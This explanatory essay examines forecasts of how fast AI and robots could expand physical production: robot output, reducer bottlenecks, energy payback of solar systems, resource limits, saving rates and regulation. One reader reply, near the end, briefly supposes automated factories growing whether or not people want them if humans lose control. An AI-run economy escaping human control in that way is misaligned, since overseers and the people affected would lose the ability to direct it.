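The doubling time averages about three years but varies widely. Robotic arms, which do most of the factory work, are by far the slowest to double. Denain and Rivière distrust the figure for humanoids, because it is easier to grow quickly from a few hundred units and because most buyers want them for research or marketing. So far the humanoid trend has roughly held. Counterpoint counted 38,000 humanoids for the first nine months of 2026, and another quarter like the third would bring the year's total to 54,000, up from 16,000 in 2025. That would mean doubling about every seven months.

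Production could speed up if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Denain and Rivière estimated by how much from past surges in demand. American output of fighter planes, for example, grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the cases they consider most comparable, yearly growth factors were multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. They conclude that output of established kinds of robot could double every 10 to 16 months. The same method gives 10 to 20 months for robotic arms alone, because their growth starts from only 9 percent a year. The range of 1.4 to 2.2 leaves out drones during the war in Ukraine, whose growth factor rose only 1.2-fold by the study's own figures.

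Building new factories causes the main delay at first. It usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, or six to nine if done regardless of cost, and more than two years in most Western countries. Western firms can save time by converting existing plants. Ford switched a large factory in Louisville from petrol cars to electric ones in eight to ten months.

Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 to 120,000 people could run them, which looks low. RoboFab is planned to have 500 staff in 70,000 square feet, and at that density the new factories would need almost 800,000 people. Larger plants would need fewer people per robot, but they would have to use labor at least six times as efficiently to reach the study's range. Even 800,000 workers is only about 5 percent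 of American manufacturing employment, so staffing would make the changeover harder but wouldn't prevent it.

### Why gearboxes could limit humanoids

Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, so even a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of them. The scarcest part is the reducer, a compact gearbox between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast with little turning force, while a robot's elbow has to move slowly and lift a load. A reducer with a ratio of 100 to 1 slows a motor from 3,000 turns a minute to 30 and multiplies its turning force almost a hundredfold. Its gears have to be accurate to within micrometres.

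A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 reducers. Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each type of reducer by the number of that type in a fairly simple humanoid.

| Type of reducer | Typical use | World output a year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids possible a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
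| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1,000,000 |

The cap of 500,000 a year is about nine times the likely output for 2026. It is too high in one respect, because it assumes that humanoid makers could buy every suitable reducer in the world, leaving none for other machines. More dexterous hands would lower the cap further. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, which could triple the number of reducers a robot needs.

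But the cap is based on current output, and suppliers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière expect them to make at least four times as many reducers by 2030, and think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold. Making reducers requires gear-cutting and grinding machines, but not the clean rooms that chips need, so here robot production depends directly on machine tools. If the number of gear-cutting machines doubled every 3.6 years, as it did in wartime America, a tenfold increase would take 12 years. Reducer makers could expand faster by running their machines for longer and taking capacity from other industries, such as car gearboxes, but a 30-fold increase would be harder to achieve this way.

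If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume ordinary engineers and workers do all the work. Robots that helped build factories and reducers would speed this up, though mainly after the first few waves of production.

### What AI could do with human workers first

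Physical output might start to rise before better robots are available. The first stage of Forethought's industrial explosion is "AI-directed human labour", in which people do the physical work and AI systems tell them how. Workers might carry phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch and advise them as they work. It could use the same data to improve a whole factory's methods, or to coordinate thousands of people on a building project.

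Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three gains, each worth checking, to get 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, and round down.

The first doubling comes from making every worker as good as the best. Davidson and Hadshar cite studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one. A twofold gain therefore assumes that the gap is at the top of this range and that advice could close all of it. Imas finds in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that AI has mostly helped less skilled workers more, which narrows the gap, though there are notable exceptions. But a bricklayer's speed also depends on strength and years of practice, which advice can't supply quickly. If AI closed half the gap, workers would produce 1.25 to 1.5 times as much.

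The threefold gain from better-run organisations is the least convincing. It is based on top firms being about three times as productive as average ones. But top firms also tend to have better workers, so multiplying this gain by the first probably counts some of the same advantage twice. Binder's much lower figures for better management imply a gain of about 1.2-fold, or 1.5-fold if AI closed the whole gap between average and top factories.

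The gain would not be immediate either. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to study American manufacturers, using data from 2017 and 2021. Manufacturers that adopted industrial AI became less productive at first, and unfinished goods piled up in their plants. Early adopters that got through this dip later grew faster on average. Older firms had more trouble than young ones. The AI of that period was far less capable than the AI Forethought envisions, but a factory would still have to reorganise its work around any new system.

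The last doubling would come from office workers moving to manual jobs once AI had taken over their old ones. This is plausible in countries where at least half of all jobs are not manual, and newcomers learned factory work quickly in the war plants. But with the same equipment, doubling the number of workers would multiply output by only about 1.5 (2^0.6), according to the production formula used earlier, which has an exponent of 0.6 on labour.

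| Source of the gain | Forethought | More cautious |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.25–1.5 |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | 1.2–1.5 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.5 |
| All three multiplied | 12 | 2.3–3.4 |

A two- or threefold gain would still be enormous, and it would come when factories most needed extra labor to build the first robots, but it could happen only once.

### Starting from a small automated sector

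Binder calculates what would happen after full automation. His simplest model has two parts: today's economy, which stays the same size, and an automated sector of robots and factories that starts from nothing. Each year the old economy gives the new sector a fixed share of its output as a seed, and the new sector reinvests everything it makes. If *K* is the automated sector's capital, then

yearly increase in *K* = *gK* + *sY*

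where *g* is the maximum growth rate, *Y* is the old economy's yearly output and *s* is the share it contributes. After *t* years the automated sector has

*K* = (*sY* / *g*) × (e^(*gt*) − 1)

Changing the seed share *s* multiplies the automated sector's size at every date by the same factor, but doesn't affect how fast the sector grows.

This example assumes an economy that produces $1 trillion a year and has $3 trillion of capital, roughly the American ratio of capital to output, with *g* at 0.6 a year. Binder counts total output as having doubled once the automated sector has as much capital as the old economy.

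| Share of output given as seed | Automated capital after 5 years | Growth of automated sector in year 6 | Years until total output doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | $4.1 trillion | 87% | 4.5 |
| 1% | $320 billion | 87% | 8.7 |
| 0.1% | $32 billion | 87% | 12.5 |

Cutting the seed 130-fold delays the doubling by eight years, after which the two economies grow at the same pace. Growth is slightly faster in year 6 because the seed is still arriving, then settles at 82 percent a year. Binder treats 13 percent as a rough upper limit because Americans now invest that share of output in physical capital, including housing.

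These dates may be too late. An automated sector that grows at a rate of 0.6 a year from its own output must produce at least 60 cents a year for each dollar of capital, while the old economy in the example produces 33 cents. The automated sector would therefore match the old economy's output with just over half as much capital. With a 13 percent seed, this would happen after about 3.6 years instead of 4.5.

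The very small seeds are less realistic. A sector that starts with 0.1 percent of national output would have to buy most of its parts from outside for years, and would need enough capital to build its own complete supply chain.

### Rearranging the whole economy

Binder's fuller model divides the American economy into 71 sectors instead of just old and new. A computer program finds the fastest route from today's mix of industries to the mix that grows fastest. The model assumes that no sector can produce more than its equipment allows, that people keep consuming as much as they do now, and that foreign trade stays the same.

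Machinery and metal production double within months, because both are small today and can draw on the rest of the economy. Energy takes longest because it is already a large industry, so other sectors can add less to it, and because power plants need a lot of capital. Binder measures the economy's size by its energy production because everything else depends on energy. The table shows how many years energy production takes to grow if new plants start working immediately.

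| How plants run | Twice today's energy | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Day and night | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

With plants running day and night, the first doubling takes 2.4 years and the third only 1.1. By then the economy has nearly reached the mix of industries that grows fastest.

Construction delays and consumption lengthen the changeover. The next table shows how many years energy production takes to double once and, in brackets, twice, if plants run day and night.

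| Share of output people save and invest | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 (4.5) | 4.3 (6.6) | 5.8 (8.4) |
| 30% | 3.8 (6.6) | 5.3 (8.5) | 6.7 (more than 10) |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling, and *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* gives the result as "within about four years". The four-year figure depends on a country investing far more than it does today, as it might in an arms race. Private investment is now about 18 percent of American output, and if people saved 20 percent, energy production would take almost six years to double even without construction delays. Saving more than about 70 percent wouldn't shorten the time further, because the machinery and construction industries can't expand any faster.

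Binder let the program dismantle existing buildings and machines and use the pieces elsewhere, but this saved at most a few months. Most existing capital is either in use or, like housing, of little help in building factories.

The program also plans every investment years ahead and never builds the wrong plant, which no real economy does. Real firms would first have to believe the boom was coming, and some would wait to see whether their competitors' automated factories worked. On the other hand, an economy close to full automation would probably have already built up its robot and machinery industries, which would shorten the changeover.

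Binder's model reaches 20 million robots in about the fourth year, which he finds broadly comparable with the Epoch AI study's figure of 5 to 15 million humanoids produced a year by 2030. The comparison is too generous, because his robots are all in the United States and the study covers the whole world. China made about 78 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. An American boom that relied on American robot factories would start from a much smaller base, and new factories there take over two years to build. With one or two years added for the first robot factories, energy production would double about five to seven years after the arrival of a robot that can do any manual job.

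### Would advanced chips hold everything up?

Robots and the computers that direct them need chips, and some readers of Binder's work suspect that chips would be the bottleneck. One commenter on the first post in the series argued that chipmaking is so complex, with such long lead times, that even enormous spending might not expand it quickly enough, though the shortage might not appear until about the fourth doubling. The same commenter still thinks chips are unlikely to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. Another commenter suggested that the problem concerns only the most advanced chips, which require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. These machines print the finest circuit patterns and may be hard to make in larger numbers. Production of older types of chip would be much easier to scale up.

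Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital a growing economy needs, even if they cost far more than he assumes, and that chipmakers could make up for long lead times by building more plants. A rough calculation supports this. An economy growing at a continuous rate of 0.6 a year becomes 3.3 times as large in two years. If a chip plant takes two years to build, chipmakers always have to order enough plants for an economy 3.3 times the present size. If chip plants would otherwise be 2 percent of all capital, ordering that far ahead raises the figure to about 7 percent of the original total, which would slow growth only a little.

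But the calculation works only once growth is steady. At the beginning nobody will have ordered the extra plants, so for the first two years the economy would have only the chips that existing plants can make. Even an industry with a small share of capital may not be able to expand quickly. The wartime thread grinders were few, yet whole factories depended on them. Binder admits that he has not studied chips in detail and that his broad industry groups could hide a bottleneck.

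The number of chips needed for the changeover depends mostly on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. On Binder's central assumption, one server with eight AI chips can replace about 130 people. Replacing all 15.2 million people in American manufacturing would take about 117,000 servers, or just under a million chips, and cost $50 billion. If the work needed a hundred times as much computing, which is within the range of expert estimates, chips would limit the changeover from its first year. It would take 94 million chips and cost $5 trillion, nearly as much as all the capital American manufacturers now own.

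## Which physical limits would set the shortest doubling time?

Energy would probably limit the growth of an automated economy before ores did. With today's solar panels, the economy in Binder's model could double in about 17 months at best. A much lighter solar power system, which nobody has built, might let energy production double in ten days to a month. Chips and robots would probably take longer than that to double in number. Energy use on Earth could also double only about ten more times from today's level.

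### Poorer ores and the end of oil

Miners usually take the richest ore first, so a growing economy has to dig up more rock for each tonne of metal. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that if ore contains half as much metal, a mine needs twice as much equipment per tonne of metal. Copper ore contained about 2 percent metal in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent today. Doubling the economy would leave miners with ore containing about 0.37 percent, so they would need about 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne (0.5 / 0.37). The table gives Binder's estimates for several metals.

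| Equipment per tonne, compared with today | Economy 2 times larger | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Dysprosium goes into the strong magnets in many electric motors. It occurs mixed with other rare earths, so miners would have to extract 50 to 100 times as much material as the dysprosium they wanted.

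These increases would barely slow growth, because mining is only about 1 percent of output, according to Binder. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines all needed five times as much equipment, the maximum growth rate would fall from 0.79 a year to 0.78.

Copper could still become a harder limit than the table suggests. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. An economy ten times as large that used copper in the same way would need another 7,200 million tonnes, but Binder cites estimates of only 5,000 to 6,000 million tonnes for all remaining resources, including undiscovered ones. In rock containing less than about 0.1 percent copper, the copper atoms are locked inside ordinary minerals, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder accepts that his extrapolation probably stops holding at around ten times today's economy. Before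 then, manufacturers would probably switch to aluminium, which is far more abundant. An aluminium wire is thicker than a copper wire that carries the same current, but weighs half as much.

Oil would run short sooner. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover roughly 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that building a second copy of today's capital stock would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including fuel for transport and other uses during construction. At that rate, the recoverable oil would run out when the economy reached two and a half to three times its present size. Binder also says a fourfold expansion would largely exhaust the recoverable oil, but that figure seems to count only the oil used to make the capital.

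Rising costs would slow growth well before oil ran out. If oil and gas producers needed five times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58 a year, and the doubling time would rise from 10.6 to 14.3 months. Natural gas could support an economy eight to ten times as large as today's, and coal could last much longer. Chemical plants can turn either into liquid fuel. But burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate, so Binder also calculates how fast an economy could grow without fossil fuels.

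### Why solar power slows growth

A gas-fired power station needs little capital relative to the electricity it supplies, because its energy comes from fuel that formed millions of years ago. A solar farm needs no fuel, but its builders must use almost all the energy and materials it requires before it generates anything. If a power system's energy payback time is *T* years, the system can't grow faster than 1/*T* a year, even if nothing else limits its growth.

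In Part 4 of his series, Binder replaces the fossil fuels in his model with electricity from today's large solar farms. This raises the payback time for electricity generation from 30 days to about 1.6 years, which would cap growth at 0.64 a year even if the economy built only solar farms. Because it has to build much else, its maximum growth rate falls from 1.15 a year to 0.48, and the doubling time rises from about 7 months to 17.

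Part 1 starts from a slower economy, with a growth rate of 0.79, and tries several ways of generating electricity.

| Source of electricity | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Today's mix, mostly fossil fuels | 0.79 | 11 |
| Solar without batteries, 2023 costs | 0.61 | 14 |
| Nuclear, projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 |
| Solar with batteries, projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 |
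| Solar with batteries, 2023 costs | 0.37 | 22 |

The batteries in this table hold only four hours of electricity, which isn't enough to last the night, so an economy that relied on solar power alone would grow more slowly than the last two rows suggest. The rate of 0.61 for solar without batteries is hard to reconcile with the lower rate of 0.48 in Part 4, whose economy needs less capital in other respects. The two calculations probably use different assumptions about the cost of panels or storage. Still, in both calculations, an economy powered by today's solar technology would take a good deal longer than a year to double.

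An economy could postpone this slowdown by burning gas and coal for its first few doublings and using the energy to build solar farms. Better panels would also help. Shulman says in the 80,000 Hours interview that the leading panels already repay their energy in less than a year. Thin-film panels in equatorial deserts do so in about eight months.

### Solar power that repays its energy in days

In Part 4, Binder tries to estimate how short the energy payback time could become by designing a solar power system that takes as little energy as possible to build. He allows for decades of engineering progress but no speculative physics.

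More efficient smelters would not help much, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry requires to turn ore into metal. Binder therefore saves energy mainly by using less material. Today's solar panels last about 25 years, and most of their mass protects them from the weather. If the number of panels doubled every few weeks, a panel that lasted one year would be good enough.

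His panel is a plastic film that robots unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, like a sheet of good office paper. Inside are two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. At a sunny site, averaged over day and night, a square metre delivers

200 watts of sunlight × 0.25 efficiency × 0.8 for dust, heat and other losses = 40 watts

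Making that square metre takes 4.08 million joules. At 40 joules a second, the panel generates that much energy in 102,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Including the cables and converters that collect the electricity raises this to 1.7 days.

Most users would be further away and would also need power at night. Binder chooses iron-air batteries for storage, which turn iron ore into iron when they charge and rust it when they discharge. They return only about 55 percent of the electricity, but the ore costs almost nothing. Lithium-ion batteries return 85 to 90 percent but take far more energy to make.

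| Distance to the user (km) | Payback without storage (days) | Payback with storage (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 500 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.4 |
| 3,000 | 43.1 | 28.4 |

Over long distances, batteries shorten the payback time because they reduce the metal needed in the power line. Without them, the line carries a lot of power at noon and none at night. Losses rise with the square of the current, so this line needs about 2.5 times as much metal as one that carries the same total energy at a steady rate.

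At 1,000 km, the panels account for only about a sixth of the energy needed to build the system. If making them took twice as much energy as Binder thinks, the payback time would rise from 10.4 days to about 12. Uncertainty about the energy needed to make the untested film therefore has a limited effect on the estimate of roughly ten days.

### Factories and delays

These payback times leave out the factories that make the panels, cables and batteries. A one-year aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes 2.6 trillion joules to build and uses about 62 trillion joules a year to make aluminium, so it uses as much energy in 16 days as went into building it. If the cell ran for a year, its construction would add only about 4 percent to the energy cost of the metal.

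When growth is fast, though, most factories are new and have made little so far. Shulman makes the same point about the plants that make chips and solar panels. In a system that grows at a rate *g* per day, the average factory is 1/*g* days old, so the energy cost of factories per panel rises in proportion to *g*. For the 1,000 km design with storage, Binder's figures give

payback time in days = 10.4 + 154*g*

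Since the growth rate is 1 divided by the payback time,

*g* × (10.4 + 154*g*) = 1

The solution is *g* = 0.054 per day, which means doubling in 13 days. If the calculation left out the resources the factories require, the doubling time would be 7 days.

Making the materials and building the factories also takes time. Binder thinks robots could build most of the plants in two to three weeks and the hottest furnaces in up to five, because a furnace's lining cracks unless it warms up slowly. These delays raise the doubling time to 16 days. Across the four designs that Binder works out in full (with or without storage, at 0 or 1,000 km), the doubling time ranges from 9 to 23 days. If transport and waiting add up to 12 days at every step in the supply chain, the range becomes about ten days to a month.

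The factory designs are the weakest part of this calculation. Claude worked out the lightest plant that could do each job, and most of these designs are lighter than their present-day equivalents. As a check, Binder repeated the calculation with the amount of capital that American industry uses today, and the doubling time at 1,000 km rose from 13 days to 32, not counting any construction delays.

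Shulman had also suggested that energy production could eventually double in a month. He pointed out that the price of solar panels had fallen from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to about $1, and thought another tenfold improvement was within physical limits. Prices are a weak guide to energy use, since they also include wages and profits, but Binder's much more detailed calculation gives a similar result.

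Several parts of the system are not yet in use on a large scale. Panels with two perovskite layers have reached 28 percent efficiency in the laboratory, but Binder expects full-size panels to reach 22 to 25 percent and uses the higher figure. A catalyst in the iron-air battery has run for only hundreds of hours, well short of the 8,760 in a year.

Short-lived panels would matter less during growth than afterward. With a doubling time of 16 days, only about 2 percent of the panels would be more than three months old. Once growth stopped, the whole system would need replacing every year.

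### Chips and robots could take longer

Even with free energy, Binder's economy could reach a growth rate of only about 1.5 a year if other industries kept their present methods. Doubling in 16 days requires a rate of about 16 a year, so those industries would need to reproduce their own equipment roughly ten times as fast.

Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but robots, vehicles and chips could. These products need many more stages of production, and he finds them harder to analyse from basic physics than solar panels.

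His own solar power system hints at the difficulty with chips. Its converters contain silicon switches, which take only about 1 percent of the energy needed to build the 1,000 km system. But the plant that makes the switches has to run for 151 days to handle as much energy as went into building it, so the plant accounts for 11 percent of the factory term in the formula above. Computer chips need far more elaborate plants than these switches.

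The time a chip spends in the plant could also matter. If a chip took two months to make from a blank wafer, demand in an economy that doubled every 16 days would grow 13-fold while it was being made. The plants would therefore need 13 chips in production for every one the economy could use at the start.

### Would experience make production much faster?

Production methods usually improve as an industry makes more of its product. Economists describe this with a learning curve, which relates a product's cost to the total number made so far. Forethought collected estimates of how many times production has to double before the cost halves.

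| Industry | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |

The figure for robots comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not publish its raw data. Davidson and Hadshar don't trust the figure and think robots will need one to five doublings. They argue that if robots cost half as much to make, the number of robots can grow twice as fast.

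They then extend the curve to the largest number of robots the Earth could support. People have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far. About 200,000 terawatts (trillion watts) of sunlight reach the Earth. If robots used 5 percent of it and each ran on 100 watts, like a human body, there could be 100 trillion of them. That is a billion times as many as today, or nine factors of ten.

If the doubling time falls tenfold each time the number of robots grows 100,000-fold, a billionfold increase in robots would shorten it by a factor of about 63 (10^(9/5)), from an initial one year to about six days. In the middle case, the doubling time falls tenfold with each thousandfold increase in robots, so the same billionfold increase would shorten it from one year to about nine hours.

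This extrapolation is much too optimistic, mainly because it counts only robots. A growing robot population also needs steelworks, power stations, chemical plants and machine tools, which the world has been building for a long time. Using 5 percent of the Earth's sunlight would mean producing about 560 times as much energy as today, not a billion times. If older industries also grew about 560-fold, they would have only nine doublings in which to improve.

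| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Final doubling time if experience grows a billionfold | If it grows 560-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days | 3.4 months |
| 3 | 9 hours | 6 weeks |

The last column is probably a better guide for the whole system, though it could be too pessimistic for new products. Makers of perovskite film, for example, have little experience and could improve very quickly.

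Some costs also don't fall with experience. Oxford research summarised by the energy newsletter Volts found that coal, oil and gas cost about as much today as they did 140 years ago, after inflation. Over several decades, solar panels, wind power and batteries became about 10 percent cheaper each year. Even at that rate, a thousandfold fall in cost would take 66 years. In Forethought's middle case, a similar improvement would take about six years. This might be possible if production itself drives progress, but not if progress depends on slow experiments and research done alongside production.

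A doubling time of nine hours also conflicts with Binder's physical analysis. Even if every material in his solar power system took only the minimum energy that chemistry allows, and users needed no storage, long power lines or new factories, processing materials and installing the panels would keep the doubling time at about 22 hours. Different technology might do better, but panels installed at sunset would still produce no power until morning.

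### What fast-growing organisms prove

Some cyanobacteria and microscopic algae double every couple of hours in good conditions, using little more than sunlight, water, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals, so very fast self-copying is physically possible. But as Binder points out, they don't generate electricity, build large stable structures or send energy over long distances, all of which an industrial economy needs.

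Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought look at animals instead, because an animal's brain lets it behave in more complicated ways. A fruit fly grows from egg to adult in about a week and can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population in ideal conditions could double in a day or so. A rat population can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that days or weeks would be a reasonable lower limit on the doubling time for robots.

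Rats and flies are less self-sufficient than this comparison suggests. They eat other organisms, which have already captured the energy and made the complicated molecules the animals need, including some vitamins. In the terms used for self-copying factories, rats and flies have low closure. A laboratory rat colony can double in six weeks only while someone supplies it with feed, and the farms that grow the feed can't double that fast. Animals also build themselves mostly out of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen at moderate temperatures, without a blast furnace or a chip plant.

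Shortages also keep most organisms far below their fastest growth rates. Shulman estimates that plants and other photosynthetic life capture about 100 terawatts, roughly a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Much of the open ocean has little life because nutrients sink out of the sunlit water, so algae that could double in hours hardly grow there.

The last stage of the industrial explosion Forethought describes is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things, perhaps atom by atom. Smaller machines can often work faster, as the Autofac's designer argued. But Binder notes that if tiny machines stored energy overnight and sent it across a country, they would still need batteries and power lines, so he expects their doubling time to be measured in weeks too. He can't rule out energy production doubling in several days if the machines did all their work next to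 where they collected sunlight.

### Where growth on Earth would stop

The world uses about 18 terawatts today. The table shows how many times that could double before reaching various limits. The solar figures assume Binder's thin panels, which deliver 40 watts per square metre.

| Limit | Terawatts | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|
| Known reserves of caesium and iodine run out | 100 | 2.5 |
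| Panels cover a tenth of all land | 600 | 5.1 |
| Heat from nuclear or fossil fuels warms the Earth by about 0.7°C | 1,200 | 6.1 |
| Panels cover all land | 6,000 | 8.4 |
| Industry uses a tenth of all sunlight | 20,000 | 10.1 |
| Industry uses all sunlight | 200,000 | 13.4 |

Engineers could probably get around the first limit, the supply of caesium and iodine for the perovskite layers. Binder says that seawater could supply more iodine and that panels without caesium should be possible. Tin would run short at around 1,000 terawatts, but known copper resources would last until panels covered at least a quarter of the land.

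Covering all the land would leave no room for farms, forests or cities, so the practical limit is probably lower unless people also use the oceans. Shulman imagines solar platforms floating on the oceans. The 80,000 Hours interview assumes that industry could plausibly collect at least a tenth of all sunlight.

Nuclear power needs far less land but adds heat to the planet. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth must radiate into space. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Because the heat an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, an extra 1 percent, or 1,200 terawatts, would raise the Earth's temperature by about a quarter of a percent, or roughly 0.7°C, before counting further warming from effects such as extra water vapour. Three more doublings of this added heat would bring the increase to between 5 and 6°C.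 Shulman notes that with enough nuclear power stations, the oceans would eventually boil. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because they mostly collect sunlight that would have warmed the surface anyway.

If energy production doubled once a year, it would take a little over eight years to grow from today's level to what solar panels covering all the land could supply. With a doubling time of 16 days, it would take about four and a half months. To keep growing after that, energy-intensive industries would have to move off the planet, as Shulman suggests they could, and run on solar power collected in space.

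## Would a society grow that fast, and what would follow?

A society that could double its output every year would probably choose to grow more slowly, because people want to consume some of what they produce. On common assumptions about saving, output would double roughly every two years. Governments could regulate to slow growth further, but competition between countries would make those limits hard to maintain. Even a few years of such growth could change the balance of power between countries.

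### How much would people save?

The maximum growth rate assumes that owners reinvest everything. To estimate what would happen if people also consumed some of the output, Binder uses a standard formula from economics, the Ramsey rule, in *The AI Industrial Explosion*:

*g* = (*r* − *ρ*) / *η*

- *g* is the growth rate people would choose, given how they value consumption now and later.
- *r* is the maximum growth rate, which is also the yearly return on investment.
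- *ρ* (rho) is the discount rate, the rate at which people value consumption less the longer they have to wait for it.
- *η* (eta) is the elasticity of marginal utility. If consumption rises by 1 percent, an extra dollar becomes *η* percent less valuable. With an *η* of 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. With an *η* of 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

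The formula is easier to understand as *r* = *ρ* + *ηg*. A dollar invested for a year earns *r*. People discount a year's wait by *ρ*, and since they will be richer by then, an extra dollar will also be worth *ηg* less to them. If *r* is higher than *ρ* + *ηg*, people gain by saving more. Saving more speeds up growth, which raises *ηg* until the two sides are equal.

Binder starts from a maximum growth rate of 0.59 a year, which allows for construction delays, and gets a chosen rate of 0.32, or a doubling time of about 2.2 years. For plants that never stop, he gets 0.57 a year, or 1.2 years. These results correspond to an *η* of 1.5 and a *ρ* of 10 percent a year. The table applies the formula to other values, again starting from 0.59, and gives doubling times in years. (The middle figure differs slightly from Binder's because of rounding.)

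| | *ρ* = 2% | *ρ* = 10% | *ρ* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *η* = 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| *η* = 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| *η* = 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.8 |

Binder cites estimates of *η* between about 1 and 2, and a survey of more than 200 economists that gave an average of 1.35. A discount rate of 10 percent is high. If investments returned 5 percent, people that impatient would want to consume more now and less every year afterwards. A rate that high makes more sense as an allowance for danger, since saving is pointless for people who don't expect to survive. Binder notes that political instability or a risk of catastrophe could make the discount rate large enough to matter.

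The two-year result also requires people to reinvest about 55 percent of output net of wear (0.32 / 0.59). Americans now reinvest far less, and most of their investment only replaces worn-out capital. If people reinvested only a tenth of net output, the economy would take almost 12 years to double. The result therefore depends on people saving much more when returns are high. Higher saving is plausible if most income goes to companies and wealthy owners, who already save more than others.

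In his August essay, Binder gives a simpler example in which an economy reinvests half its output, and both the economy and the flow of goods to consumers double every 20 months. That figure seems to leave out construction delays, which would add perhaps half a year.

Saving more doesn't reduce consumption for long. Suppose two economies could each grow at a rate of at most 0.6 a year, and one saves 50 percent of its net output while the other saves 80 percent. People in the second economy start out consuming 40 percent as much as those in the first. They catch up after about five years, and after eight they consume 1.7 times as much.

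### Who would buy it all?

One reader of Binder's work asked who would buy a car every other day. The reader argued that companies make things because somebody eventually wants them, so if people stayed in control, the economy could grow only as fast as their demand. Even very rich people have only so many hours a day to consume things.

Ordinary demand could absorb a lot of growth. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or at least 3.3 doublings. That excludes luxuries such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care.

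Investment could also absorb much of the output, since a fast-growing economy mostly makes machinery, metals and buildings for its own use. But investment can't replace consumer demand forever. A company builds a steelworks because it expects someone to want the products made from its steel. If owners expected consumers to have all they wanted in five years, many would stop building long before then.

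Another reader replied that arms races and projects to remake the world according to a religion or ideology have no upper limit on cost. The first reader answered that these were specific scenarios rather than a normal continuation of today's economy. A further reply compared people to the native animals on a planet where someone else is building automated factories, which would grow whether or not the animals wanted their products. This comparison holds only if people do not stay in control.

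The first tenfold increase therefore doesn't depend on rivalry, but a thousandfold increase probably does. The larger increase would produce about 100 times what Binder thinks everyone would need to live like a wealthy American. People might find uses for the extra output, such as settling space, but military competition is the most convincing reason to expect growth to continue at close to the maximum rate.

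Rivalry between countries also affects how much they save. In one of Binder's examples, two countries of equal size could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by saving all their output, but one saves only half. After two years the full saver produces more than twice as much as the other, and by the same formula it would produce over seven times as much after five years. A country that feared its neighbour would find it hard to keep consuming half its output.

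### Could governments hold growth back?

Binder expects regulation to slow automation but thinks it would be very hard to stop. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighbouring state, which would collect the profits. If the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI systems, and the temptation to do so would always remain.

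The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo makes a similar argument in a summary of his interview with Rodriguez. He expects enormous pressure to convert car factories to robot production, directed by superintelligent AI, and thinks this could create a robot economy within months. That is much faster than Binder's four to five years for the first doubling of energy production, partly because Kokotajlo assumes far more capable AI.

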